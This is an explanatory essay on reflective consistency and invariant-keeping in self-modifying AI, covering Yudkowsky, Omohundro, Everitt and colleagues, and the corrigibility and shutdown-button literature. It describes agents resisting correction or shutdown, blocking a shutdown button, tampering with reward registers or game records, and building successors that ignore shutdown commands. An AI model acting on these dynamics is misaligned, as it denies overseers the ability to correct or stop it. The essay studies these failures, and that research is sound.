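# Consistency under reflection in self-modifying AI, and the problem of keeping an invariant

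## What does it mean for a self-modifying AI to be consistent under reflection?

A self-modifying AI is a program that can change its own code, goals or way of making decisions. Each change in effect builds a successor that replaces the old program and can make further changes. The people who build the first version can inspect it, but not the versions that will come after it. If they want a property to survive, they have to build the first program so that it passes the property on. A property that must hold for the program and every successor, whatever else changes, is called an invariant.

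In the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), worked on this problem under the name of Friendly AI, meaning AI that stays beneficial to people as it rewrites itself. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) set two conditions that seem to conflict. The AI must keep an abstract invariant through all its rewrites. It must also be consistent under reflection, which means that when it examines its own design, it should either endorse that design or change it only in ways that meet its own standards. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might replace itself altogether as a result. Both conditions can hold at once, but only for some kinds of invariant.

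### A chess program that can rewrite itself

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with one tries to make that number as large as possible on average. This average, called the expected utility, is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chess program's utility function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. If the program wins six games in ten, its expected utility per game is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

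*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a program of this kind to show how self-modification can go wrong. The program enters its moves as text, such as "Knight F3", and its designer intends it to look for good moves. But because of a bug, the text interface also accepts a command that replaces the program's utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board.

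In their formal model, every action has two parts. One is something the agent does in the world, and the other selects what will govern the agent at the next step. This is either a policy, which is the complete rule that turns past experience into the next action, or a utility function. An agent that keeps selecting its current policy has not modified itself. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification either, because a program that improves with practice can follow a single policy that already specifies how to respond to experience.

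Now give the chess program three possible rewrites. The figures below are for illustration only.

| Option | Expected utility by the present utility function | Expected utility by the successor's utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present program | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Install a faster search routine | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Set the utility function to "always 1" | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Hand the game to a giant list of positions and replies | 0.90 | None: the list has no utility function |

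If the program scores each option by its current utility function, it hands the game to the list, but if it scores them by the utility function it will have afterwards, it sets that function to "always 1" and plays badly from then on. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that does the second "hedonistic". Their "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how its successor will act.

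Three things might stay fixed when a program rewrites itself: its code, its goal, and the standard by which it judges changes. The realistic program in the example keeps none of its old code. It also loses its goal, at least as a working part of the machine, because the list only matches positions to replies. The program used its standard to decide on the rewrite, and consistency under reflection is a requirement on that standard. To "approve" or "endorse" a design here means only that the program computes a higher expected utility for it than for the alternatives.

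The goal and the standard for judging changes are easy to confuse because a realistic agent uses the same utility function for both. The hedonistic program starts with the same goal as the realistic one, winning at chess, but abandons it because it judges changes by a different standard. The distinction between code and goal is not sharp either. Everitt and colleagues point out that, at least where no self-modification is possible, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest utility to doing whatever the policy prescribes.

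### The requirement of 2004

Yudkowsky writes that any given human is inconsistent under reflection, since all of us have parts that we would change if we could. As an example, he imagines a man called Fred who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts other people, but his real motive is hatred, which Fred himself believes never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and look back on it with horror.

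This matters because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together, on the points where their wishes agree. He called the procedure that works this out a "dynamic". The dynamic should count only those desires that people would want it to count, so it leaves out Fred's hatred of Steve. Yudkowsky describes this as a lesser case of the rule that the whole AI must be consistent under reflection, and he notes that the rule "might involve the Friendly AI replacing itself with something else entirely".

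In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had already imagined a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would redesign itself if a later researcher wrote down a better theory of how to build Friendly AI.

By 2004, Yudkowsky's plan had come to include replacing the original system. He calls coherent extrapolated volition an *initial* dynamic, whose purpose is to find out what solution people want rather than to be the solution. The programmers write a version that works well enough to answer very complex questions, then use it to ask which dynamic for extrapolating volition people would want. They could ask more generally what the code of a Friendly AI should look like or, most generally, ask for whatever code humanity wants to run. The answer could be a different AI, a legislative procedure or a constitution. If people do not want anything to act on their extrapolated volition, the system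 performs an orderly shutdown.

This risks being circular. If the AI should follow what people would want if they were wiser, and wiser people would define wisdom differently, it is unclear where the calculation starts. Yudkowsky replies that the procedure cannot refer to its own result but can proceed in rounds. The AI first works out what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. It then works out what definition that wiser self would choose, and repeats this until the answers settle, while tracking how far they have moved from the person you are now.

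The starting point still matters because a poor initial dynamic may be unable to answer the question. As Yudkowsky puts it, one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum. Some starting points also permanently rule out later changes. Yudkowsky rejects an initial dynamic that grants every individual their own extrapolated wish, because separate wishes could never rewrite the rules for how they interact. The programmers' mistakes in those rules would last forever, and the dynamic could never become a collective one. He prefers to start with a collective dynamic, which could later turn itself into an individual one.

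### Why replacement need not break the invariant

Yudkowsky's simplest example in the essay concerns two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who hands over box A follows Fred's decision but doesn't give him what he wanted. Suppose a machine's task is to give Fred the box he would choose if he knew the facts. On Monday, it has the same information as Fred and chooses box A. On Tuesday, it learns more and chooses box B. Its answer has changed, but it is still answering the same question. This would also be true if it found a better way to look inside boxes and rewrote its code to use it.

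An invariant of this kind fixes the question the AI answers, but not its current answer or the code that produces it. The 2004 essay does not state the reconciliation in quite these words, but a conversation from the same month comes close. Metaqualia (2004), in *Re: A conversation on Friendliness*, copied to the SL4 mailing list a chat between Yudkowsky and someone named James. Yudkowsky describes starting from a well-specified invariant and constructing a process that deductively obeys it, which includes building "further editions of itself" that provably obey it too. James asks how one could prove that the invariant has the intended effects. Yudkowsky concedes that effects in the outside world remain uncertain, so a proof can cover only what the AI controls almost completely, such as its own transistors. He adds that humans lack a mathematical specification and do not know their own goals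 well enough to copy them into a machine. He therefore proposes an invariant that makes the AI's goal depend physically on whatever is in human minds, so that the programmers specify where to look rather than what is there.

This reconciliation is limited because a successor may not ask what people would want. For example, humanity's extrapolated volition could be for a constitution and no AI. A property of descent can still survive, in that each system exists because the one before it worked out that people would want it, but this is weaker than a fixed feature that every version shares. Yudkowsky guesses that the system after the initial dynamic will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds all later systems forever. But he refuses to write one into the initial dynamic, and expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

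Yudkowsky had another reason not to simply fix a goal at the start. He writes that an expected utility maximiser with a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function, including programmers who have noticed a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues list the same problem among the drawbacks of their realistic agent. To address it, Yudkowsky set out to find a utility function that people could correct, and a procedure for correcting it that would remain stable as the AI modified itself. Such an AI would allow changes to its goal while keeping its standard for judging which changes were corrections.

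In *Reflective stability*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum website, Yudkowsky defines an agent as reflectively stable "in some regard" if it will construct only successors that think similarly in that regard. So an AI can be stable with regard to whose wishes it treats as decisive, even if it is unstable with regard to its code and its present conclusions.

The entry also distinguishes reflective stability from reflective consistency, which requires only that an agent *would approve* a successor like itself. Consider a chess program that accepts any design expected to win at least half its games. It would accept another program with the same threshold, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would also accept a program that tries to win as many games as possible, which also meets the threshold. The original program is therefore not reflectively stable, because its threshold may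 disappear the first time it rewrites itself. Reflective consistency alone is not enough to preserve an invariant.

Neither property makes an AI good. Yudkowsky's example of stability is an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, which will try to build only successors that care about paperclips. Even well-intended designs may reach different results through reflection. In the 2004 essay, he accepts that different initial dynamics might settle on different final ones, each optimal by its own criterion.

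### Three problems in 2004, four in 2005

At the start of the 2004 essay Yudkowsky divides Friendly AI into three problems:

1. Maintain a well-specified abstract invariant in a goal system that modifies itself.
2. Choose something nice to do with the AI.
3. Design a framework for an abstract invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

Yudkowsky calls maintaining the invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He is comparing it with two other problems: choosing something nice, which he puts about midway in theoretical difficulty, and designing the framework, which he calls the hard part. The remark is a single sentence in brackets and is about theory, not engineering. He gives no argument for it in the essay, where he says that he is leaving out the technical side of Friendly AI, which is hard and requires mathematics. He also did not think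 that keeping the invariant would be enough. His list of ways to destroy humanity includes self-modification that keeps no invariant, such as directed evolution, but also self-improvement that keeps its invariant perfectly when the programmers have misunderstood what the invariant means.

The following January, in another message to the SL4 list, *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) defined Friendliness more sharply as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". A recursively self-improving optimizer is a system that makes itself better at reaching its goals, and so also better at making the next improvement. By a "technical" definition he meant one that supports sharp predictions. The builders should have a model of the AI that puts essentially all of its probability on outcomes in which the AI is Friendly, given the starting code, the starting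 data and chips that behave as their designer said they would. He also wanted the calculation to cover hardware faults, with explicit error rates for the transistors, and a design that a single flipped bit could not destroy.

He then broke the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which it is possible to prove that a recursively self-improving optimizer stays within the invariant.
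2. Given an invariant, devise an optimizer that proves of itself that it follows the invariant.
3. Devise a framework and a formal verification protocol that translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

The part called "relatively straightforward" in 2004 is split here into two problems, which invariants allow proofs and how to build the system that supplies the proof. Intending something good corresponds to choosing something nice. The translation problem covers much of the old hard part, and most of the message is about it, because a system can satisfy its theorem exactly when the theorem is about the wrong thing. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole chain of causes that produced it, including the programmers' fallible thinking, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. He did not expect near-certainty from this check. He mentions 90 per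 cent as the sort of confidence it might reach, and admits that he was still trying to work out how to do it.

He set a higher standard for the optimizer's proof about itself, though he allowed it to rest on an assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers). This demand for self-proof later ran into the Löbian obstacle, described in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

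## Why was keeping an invariant thought to be tractable?

In 2004 Yudkowsky called the invariant problem relatively straightforward without giving an argument, but over the next few years he and others gave two reasons for optimism. First, an agent that judges each rewrite by its present goal should reject rewrites that would damage that goal. Second, an agent does not have to assess every program it might become, because it can restrict itself to rewrites that it can verify.

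### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He knows that if he takes it he will commit murder, and he now thinks murder is terrible, so he refuses. He might be content with his new values once he had them, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour, because he makes the decision using the values he has now.

Some people thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could always edit its own source code and break any constraint. In a 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008, Yudkowsky replied that being able to change one's motives does not give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. *Will an AI's utility function change over time?*, an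 AI safety Q&A page, uses the same kind of example to explain why an agent would generally keep its goals.

For a machine with a utility function, the argument has five steps:

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its present utility function.
2. Replacing that function is one of the available actions, so the agent evaluates it like any other.
3. The agent predicts that its successor will act on the new function.
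4. A successor with a different goal will usually achieve less of the present goal.
5. The agent therefore keeps its present function.

This reasoning applies whatever the goal is. A murderer would refuse a pill that made him peaceful for the same reason that Gandhi refuses his. Step 4 includes the word "usually" because the agent has no separate rule against changing its goal. It refuses only when it calculates that refusing would better serve its current goal.

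### Omohundro's version

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro generalized the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes several "drives", which are tendencies he expects in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is the tendency to preserve its utility function. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, explains the reasoning using the example of a chess-playing robot.

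Unlike most of the robot's actions, a change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards. The benefit of a more efficient algorithm recurs in every later game, and so does the harm from a subtle change of goal. The robot therefore has good reason to study its own workings before it alters them. It also has reason to write its goal down explicitly. The first programmers may have left the goal buried in a complicated algorithm, and later versions of the robot will make their own changes, which can serve the original goal only if it is clear. Omohundro's example of what could go wrong is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them.

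All this assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will acquire one, because an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. An AI that examined its own design would find such flaws and remove them if doing so did not take too many resources. But the goal-preservation argument applies only once the goal is consistent, so it cannot determine how the AI should repair its preferences. The traveller could become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, but does not yet have a single utility function by which to choose among them.

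Omohundro also considers forbidding self-modification, and thinks it hopeless. If changing its code would serve the system's goal, the system will treat a barrier around the code as another problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to run the improved computations, or add a layer of software on top of its own and edit that instead. He concludes that people should accept self-improvement and concentrate on how the improved systems behave. If he is right, an invariant that the agent's own standard favours is much stronger than one that depends on a barrier.

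He lists three exceptions in which an agent would change its utility function. The first is a function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for the time its stored utility function is zero. He considers this too obscure for anyone to build. In the second, the function takes up a lot of storage, and the agent deletes parts it does not expect to use.

The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is more realistic. Suppose a rival can seize 10 units of an agent's resources, and retaliating would use up 3 more and recover nothing. An agent with its original utility function would not retaliate, so a rival that understands this takes the 10. If the agent instead rewrites its function to place a high value on retaliation and shows the rival the new code, the rival leaves it alone. The original function assigns 0 to the rewrite and −10 to keeping the old goal, so the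 usual calculation favors changing the goal.

Omohundro calls these odd cases, but *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later summary on his website, Self-Aware Systems, gives examples that sound less exotic. A chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if the alternative was destruction. In the last two examples, as in Shulman's, another party can reward, threaten or destroy the agent depending on its goals. An AI that trades with people, or that people can switch off, is in that position much of the time. So the drive, though strong in an agent left to itself, is weaker when the agent can gain by bargaining over its goals.

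### Rewrites that an agent can check

An agent that intends to keep its goal can still lose it by mistake. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself in the 2006 draft and answers it by comparing the agent to the engineers who design computer chips.

Henry Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program performs multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand and don't have to judge arbitrary circuits. Similarly, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry 30 tons of traffic with a safety margin, not determine whether any possible heap of steel would carry that load.

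A self-modifying agent could search for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite keeps the invariant, and install only rewrites that had such a proof. It would reject many good rewrites because it could not prove them good, which would slow its progress but not endanger its goal. This approach is deductive self-modification, in which each new version follows from the old one by proof rather than by trial and error.

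Yudkowsky describes how engineers of his day proved a chip with 155 million transistors correct, a sensible precaution because nobody can patch a chip after it is sold. A computer could not find the proof alone because the number of possible steps grows exponentially, and people checking the proof would miss an error somewhere, so the two shared the work. A human chose each intermediate result, a complex program generated a formal proof of it, and a simple program checked every step. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might combine the human ability to navigate a large design with the machine's reliability in checking, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of rewrites. He doesn't develop the idea further, but points to Jürgen Schmidhuber's related work on the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. He mainly wants to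 persuade readers not to declare the problem unsolvable before anyone has studied it closely.

Proof is desirable, even though careful testing is much easier, because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent probability *p* of destroying the invariant, and nothing restores it afterwards, the probability that it survives *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per rewrite | After 100 rewrites | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
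|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Even a procedure that preserves the invariant in 999 of every 1,000 rewrites will probably have lost it after 1,000 rewrites. A self-modifying AI would need a much lower failure rate, which testing could hardly establish. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need to see about three million rewrites without a failure. Formal proof avoids this difficulty because, as Yudkowsky notes, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps.

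The table assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent. Either assumption could be wrong, and the two errors would have opposite effects. The failure rate might fall as the agent gets better at checking. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves with every rewrite, the invariant has a better than 99.8 per cent chance of surviving any number of rewrites, and the early rewrites are by far the most dangerous. But failures might not be independent, because a mistake in the statement of the invariant or the description of the hardware would affect every proof. If there is a 5 per cent chance of such a mistake, there is a 5 per cent chance that the invariant is worthless from the first rewrite onwards, and checking the later proofs more carefully doesn't reduce it.

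### Three ways to value a rewrite

The argument from motive depends on how the agent calculates. Everitt and colleagues put Omohundro's reasoning into mathematical form to find out where it holds. In their model, each time step yields a utility between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, one unit of utility is worth 0.9 if it arrives a step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. An agent can collect at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

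Write *u* and π for the utility function and policy the agent has when it decides, and *u*′ and π′ for those that its action installs. Let *h* be the history once the action is complete, and let V be the discounted value of everything after that. E stands for the average over what the environment might do. The hedonistic and realistic agents described earlier, and a third kind called ignorant, then value an action as follows:

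| Agent | Value of an action | Which utility function judges the future | Whose future behaviour it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*′(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)] | Whichever is installed at each step | The present policy's |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*) + γV(*h*, π)] | The present one | The present policy's |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*) + γV(*h*, π′)] | The present one | The successor's |

Suppose the chess program from the previous section plays one game per time step, with γ = 0.9. While it plays a game at its usual strength, it can keep its utility function or replace it with "always 1". As before, it wins an average of 0.6 games per step if it keeps the function, and 0.05 per step in later steps if it replaces the function.

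If the program keeps its function, all three formulas give 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it installs "always 1", the results differ:

- The hedonistic agent counts 1 for this game and 1 for every later game, which makes 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.
- The ignorant agent counts 0.6 for this game and assumes that it will go on playing as well as before, which makes 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.
- The realistic agent counts 0.6 for this game and 0.05 for each later one, which makes 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.05.

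The hedonistic agent makes the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that this happens in general, since a policy that always installs "always 1" reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) whatever else it does. They consider this the most dangerous failure because such an agent might do nothing but protect its own existence, to prevent anyone from restoring the old function, and might be hard to stop. Other hedonistic agents might be indifferent to being shut down, and the model does not determine which kind would result. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, the common method of training a system to collect reward, can create an incentive to make this change if the system is built to optimise its utility at each moment.

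The ignorant agent has no preference between keeping its goal and wrecking it, although by its own function wrecking it really yields 1.05 instead of 6. It could damage its own circuits with the same indifference. An agent might calculate this way because its designers treated it as something outside the world, which its own actions could not affect. More knowledge would not necessarily fix this, because an agent whose model of the world included self-modification would still be ignorant in this sense if the formula it maximises left out the effect on its later behaviour.

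Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. In the proof, a successor that would act worse in some situation it might really face has a lower value than the present policy, so an optimal agent does not install it. The same reasoning applies to each successor's own choice. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown that a realistic agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Designers need the newer theorem because it covers all of the agent's optimal policies, including those that break ties at random.

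The paper acknowledges that part of this is nearly true by definition, since the realistic formula measures exactly what the paper counts as good performance. The theorem also covers only situations that the agent will actually reach, so a successor may be badly designed for positions that never come up. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it does not stop the agent from tampering with its evidence. A realistic chess program will not set its utility function to "always 1", but it might alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened. Omohundro had discussed a similar case, in which a robot whose goal is to increase a stored count of games won can simply change the count. His remedy is to define utility by what happens in the world, not by the record of it. The goal-preservation argument does not supply this further condition on the utility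 function.

### Agents that make small mistakes

The theorem is about agents that always find the best action, which no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that an almost perfect agent can be much less safe than a perfect one.

They keep the same model and look at an agent whose choices are slightly suboptimal. At the start, the total discounted utility that it can expect is at most a small amount ε below the best possible. They then ask how far below the best the agent may be at a later step *t*, valuing the future afresh from that step, and prove that the expected loss is at most

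min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most utility that can be lost. The first term grows exponentially, since each step divides it by γ again. Discounting makes a loss of size δ at step *t* count for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent's error at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent begins within 1 per cent of the maximum of 10. The permitted loss is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.29 at step 11 and about 3.2 at step 34, and it reaches the maximum by step 45. Making the agent ten times more accurate (ε = 0.01) delays this by only about 22 steps.

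Tětek and colleagues construct a case that comes close to this limit. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and each policy takes an action and installs the next policy. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the good action and every policy from the 45th onwards takes the worthless one. Those later failures reduce the value measured from the first step by less than 0.1, so the agent counts as almost optimal at that step.

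The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. If some observation has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the agent can install a successor that fails completely after that observation and stay within ε = 0.1.

Other kinds of imperfection do not get worse over time. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, or a discount factor that is too low. Self-modification does not increase their worst-case loss. If the utility function is off by at most ε at every step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and for wrong beliefs it is at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bounds are 0.2 and about 1.65 out of a possible 10, and they are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Such an agent chooses perfectly given its mistaken view, so it never installs a successor that looks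 worse by that view.

The exponential result is little cause for worry if the agent discounts the future because its designers care less about later years, since by their own measure the loss is only ε. But the designers may have added discounting just to make the calculation manageable, while caring about the distant future as much as the near one. Tětek and colleagues think this is more likely, and in that case the agent treats as negligible exactly the losses its designers most want to avoid. The result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decay this way. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human steps in to correct it. They make a small correction to the earlier theorem for perfect agents, which Everitt and colleagues had stated as holding without exception, by showing that it holds with probability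 1.

### What the argument needs

Goal preservation follows only if the agent judges the future by its present utility function, takes its successor's real behaviour into account, and has no outsider offering it a good enough reason to change its goal. The work on imperfect agents adds a need for precision. In the chain of 45 policies, each of the early ones would win the full 10 if the agent kept it. A check that compared every successor with the program it replaces, and tolerated no loss, would reject the first replacement. A check that tolerated a small loss each time could accept the whole chain. Chip designers use proof because it is exact, and an imperfect agent would need it for the same reason, so the second reason for optimism supports the first.

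The realistic formula also requires the agent to predict how its successor will behave, which is hard if the successor is more intelligent. A chess program cannot predict the individual moves of a much stronger program. Yudkowsky's 2006 draft gives an example of how prediction might still be possible. When a friend drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport. Similarly, the agent would have to predict the outcome of its successor's actions without predicting each action, and a proof about the successor would have to concern that outcome.

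Even an agent that met all these conditions would protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues describe other behaviors of their realistic agent that make this worse. If its designers want its utility function to change as it learns more about what people value, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, because the later changes are losses according to its present function. It may also remove any built-in tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. It may then never discover that its picture of the world is wrong.

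## Which invariant would have to be kept?

Consistency under reflection rules out very few goals. Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, meets the requirement, and so does an AI that cares only about paperclips. The builders of a self-modifying AI therefore need some other way to choose its goal, and the AI will defend whatever they choose.

### Faults that self-improvement does not repair

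In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the title phrase to a property if a self-modifying AI could have different versions of it and, other things being equal, would choose successors with the same version as its own. His main example is goals.

The term separates faults that will probably disappear as an AI improves from faults that won't. An AI that misunderstands general relativity, or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin, does worse at almost any goal, so it has a reason to repair itself. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing loses nothing by its own standard. It could discover what its builders had meant it to want, just as it could discover general relativity by studying the world, but knowing their intention would give it no reason to change its goal.

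Yudkowsky thinks two other parts of an AI's design have the same freedom. One is the prior, the probabilities the AI assigns before it sees any evidence. An agent will normally give its successors its own prior, updated on what it has learned. If the prior lets a stranger control the agent by promising absurdly large rewards, that flaw may persist however much the agent learns about other things. The other is the decision theory, the rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. More than one such rule seems to be the best choice by its own standard. A complete invariant might therefore have to cover much more than a utility function.

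The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the same entry, agrees that such faults will not repair themselves, but draws a different lesson. Builders could try to find the right settings and make them permanent, or they could build a system that defers to human judgement, including judgements that people would reach after more thought. In the second case, the invariant would be deference. Christiano finds this approach much more promising because builders already need a way to make an AI defer to people about values, and the same method should work for priors and decision theories.

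### Proofs about the wrong thing

Two of Yudkowsky's examples from 2004 show how an AI can preserve an invariant perfectly and still not do what its programmers intended. In the first, people press a reward button when the AI pleases them, and the programmers make reward the invariant. The AI may then fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers representing total reward. In the second, the programmers train the AI to make people smile, and it acquires a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well.

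In both cases the programmers had evidence that seemed to support their choice. While the AI was weak, it could obtain reward only by pleasing people, and the only smiles it could produce were on human faces. The invariant and the programmers' intention led to the same actions until the AI had more options.

The example that Yudkowsky gave in January 2005 concerns the proof itself. He imagined a self-improving version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises the reward it receives. Suppose the builders prove that every successor will maximise the "reward channel", by which they mean the signal from a big green button attached to the machine. Let the formal definition be "the number stored in register R". The failure then takes three steps:

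1. In the first version, register R goes up when somebody presses the button.
2. The AI rewrites itself so that an internal loop adds to register R.
3. The new version still maximises the number stored in register R, so it satisfies the theorem.

Every step of the proof is correct, but "reward channel" now refers to a counter unrelated to anyone's approval. Tying the definition more closely to the button would not be enough. Yudkowsky adds that a system that worked exactly as Hutter specified would reshape everything within its reach to maximize the probability of continued reward, without regard for human lives.

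### A goal that people can correct

If builders are likely to choose the wrong invariant, they need to be able to change it later. The 2004 essay makes a modest provision for this. Yudkowsky wants a young Friendly AI to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess, when people's wishes become too chaotic to extrapolate. But an agent with a constant utility function has a reason to resist correction, and a rewrite could remove an agent's willingness to be corrected.

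In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) turned this into a formal problem. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it creates new systems or modifies itself. This last condition makes corrigibility a candidate invariant.

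"Corrigibility" rejects two easy solutions. Penalising deception gives the agent a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of "deception" misses. Making the agent uncertain about its goal does not help if the programmers misdescribed what it is uncertain about. For example, an agent built to maximise people's internal satisfaction would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist being turned off to stop it drugging people.

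Soares and colleagues then study the simplest correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The task is to combine them into a single function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
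3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious method is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and to pay a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. By spending 1 unit of its normal utility, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. With these illustrative figures, its expected utility is:

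| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay to block the press | Pay to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutdown is worth as much as normal operation. That balance is easily upset. If good luck raises the value of normal operation to 30, a shutdown reward of 10 is too small, and the agent scores 27.1 by blocking the press but only 20 by leaving the button alone.

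Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward to keep the balance. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that sees a press receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action *a*:

f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press; *a*] − E[U_S | press; *a*]

Here E[U_N | no press; *a*] is the average of U_N, after action *a*, over the cases in which nobody presses the button. The correction makes a press and no press equally valuable to the agent. The agent will not give up any value merely to change the chance of a press, and it shuts down if one occurs.

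But the same correction violates condition 4. For example, an agent might write software for heavy machinery. Machines that halt on command take slightly longer to program, so they are worth 9.99 in normal operation and 0 after a press. Machines that ignore the command are worth 10 in normal operation and −1,000 after a press. The correction adds 9.99 to the value of the first kind after a press and 1,010 to the second, so the agent values them at 9.99 and 10 and builds the machines that ignore the command. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain from ignoring the command and however great the harm. An agent that treated its own code this way would remove its shutdown behaviour the first time it was convenient to do so in a rewrite.

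The agent also acts as though nobody will ever press the button, which leads to odd behaviour. Suppose it will receive 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the plan has a value of 10 under its formula, because the coin lands heads in every case without a press. An agent that could not reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

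Soares and colleagues thought this second fault might be fixable, but they saw a real conflict between conditions 4 and 5. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the shutdown button is pressed will devote no resources to keeping its successors obedient. Telling it to put their obedience above everything else fails too, since it might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

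### Answers since 2015

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the robot knows that its estimate of utility may be wrong, which gives it a reason to let a person switch it off. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this works only if the robot is already trying to serve human utility. The approach therefore does not resolve the example of the drugged humans.

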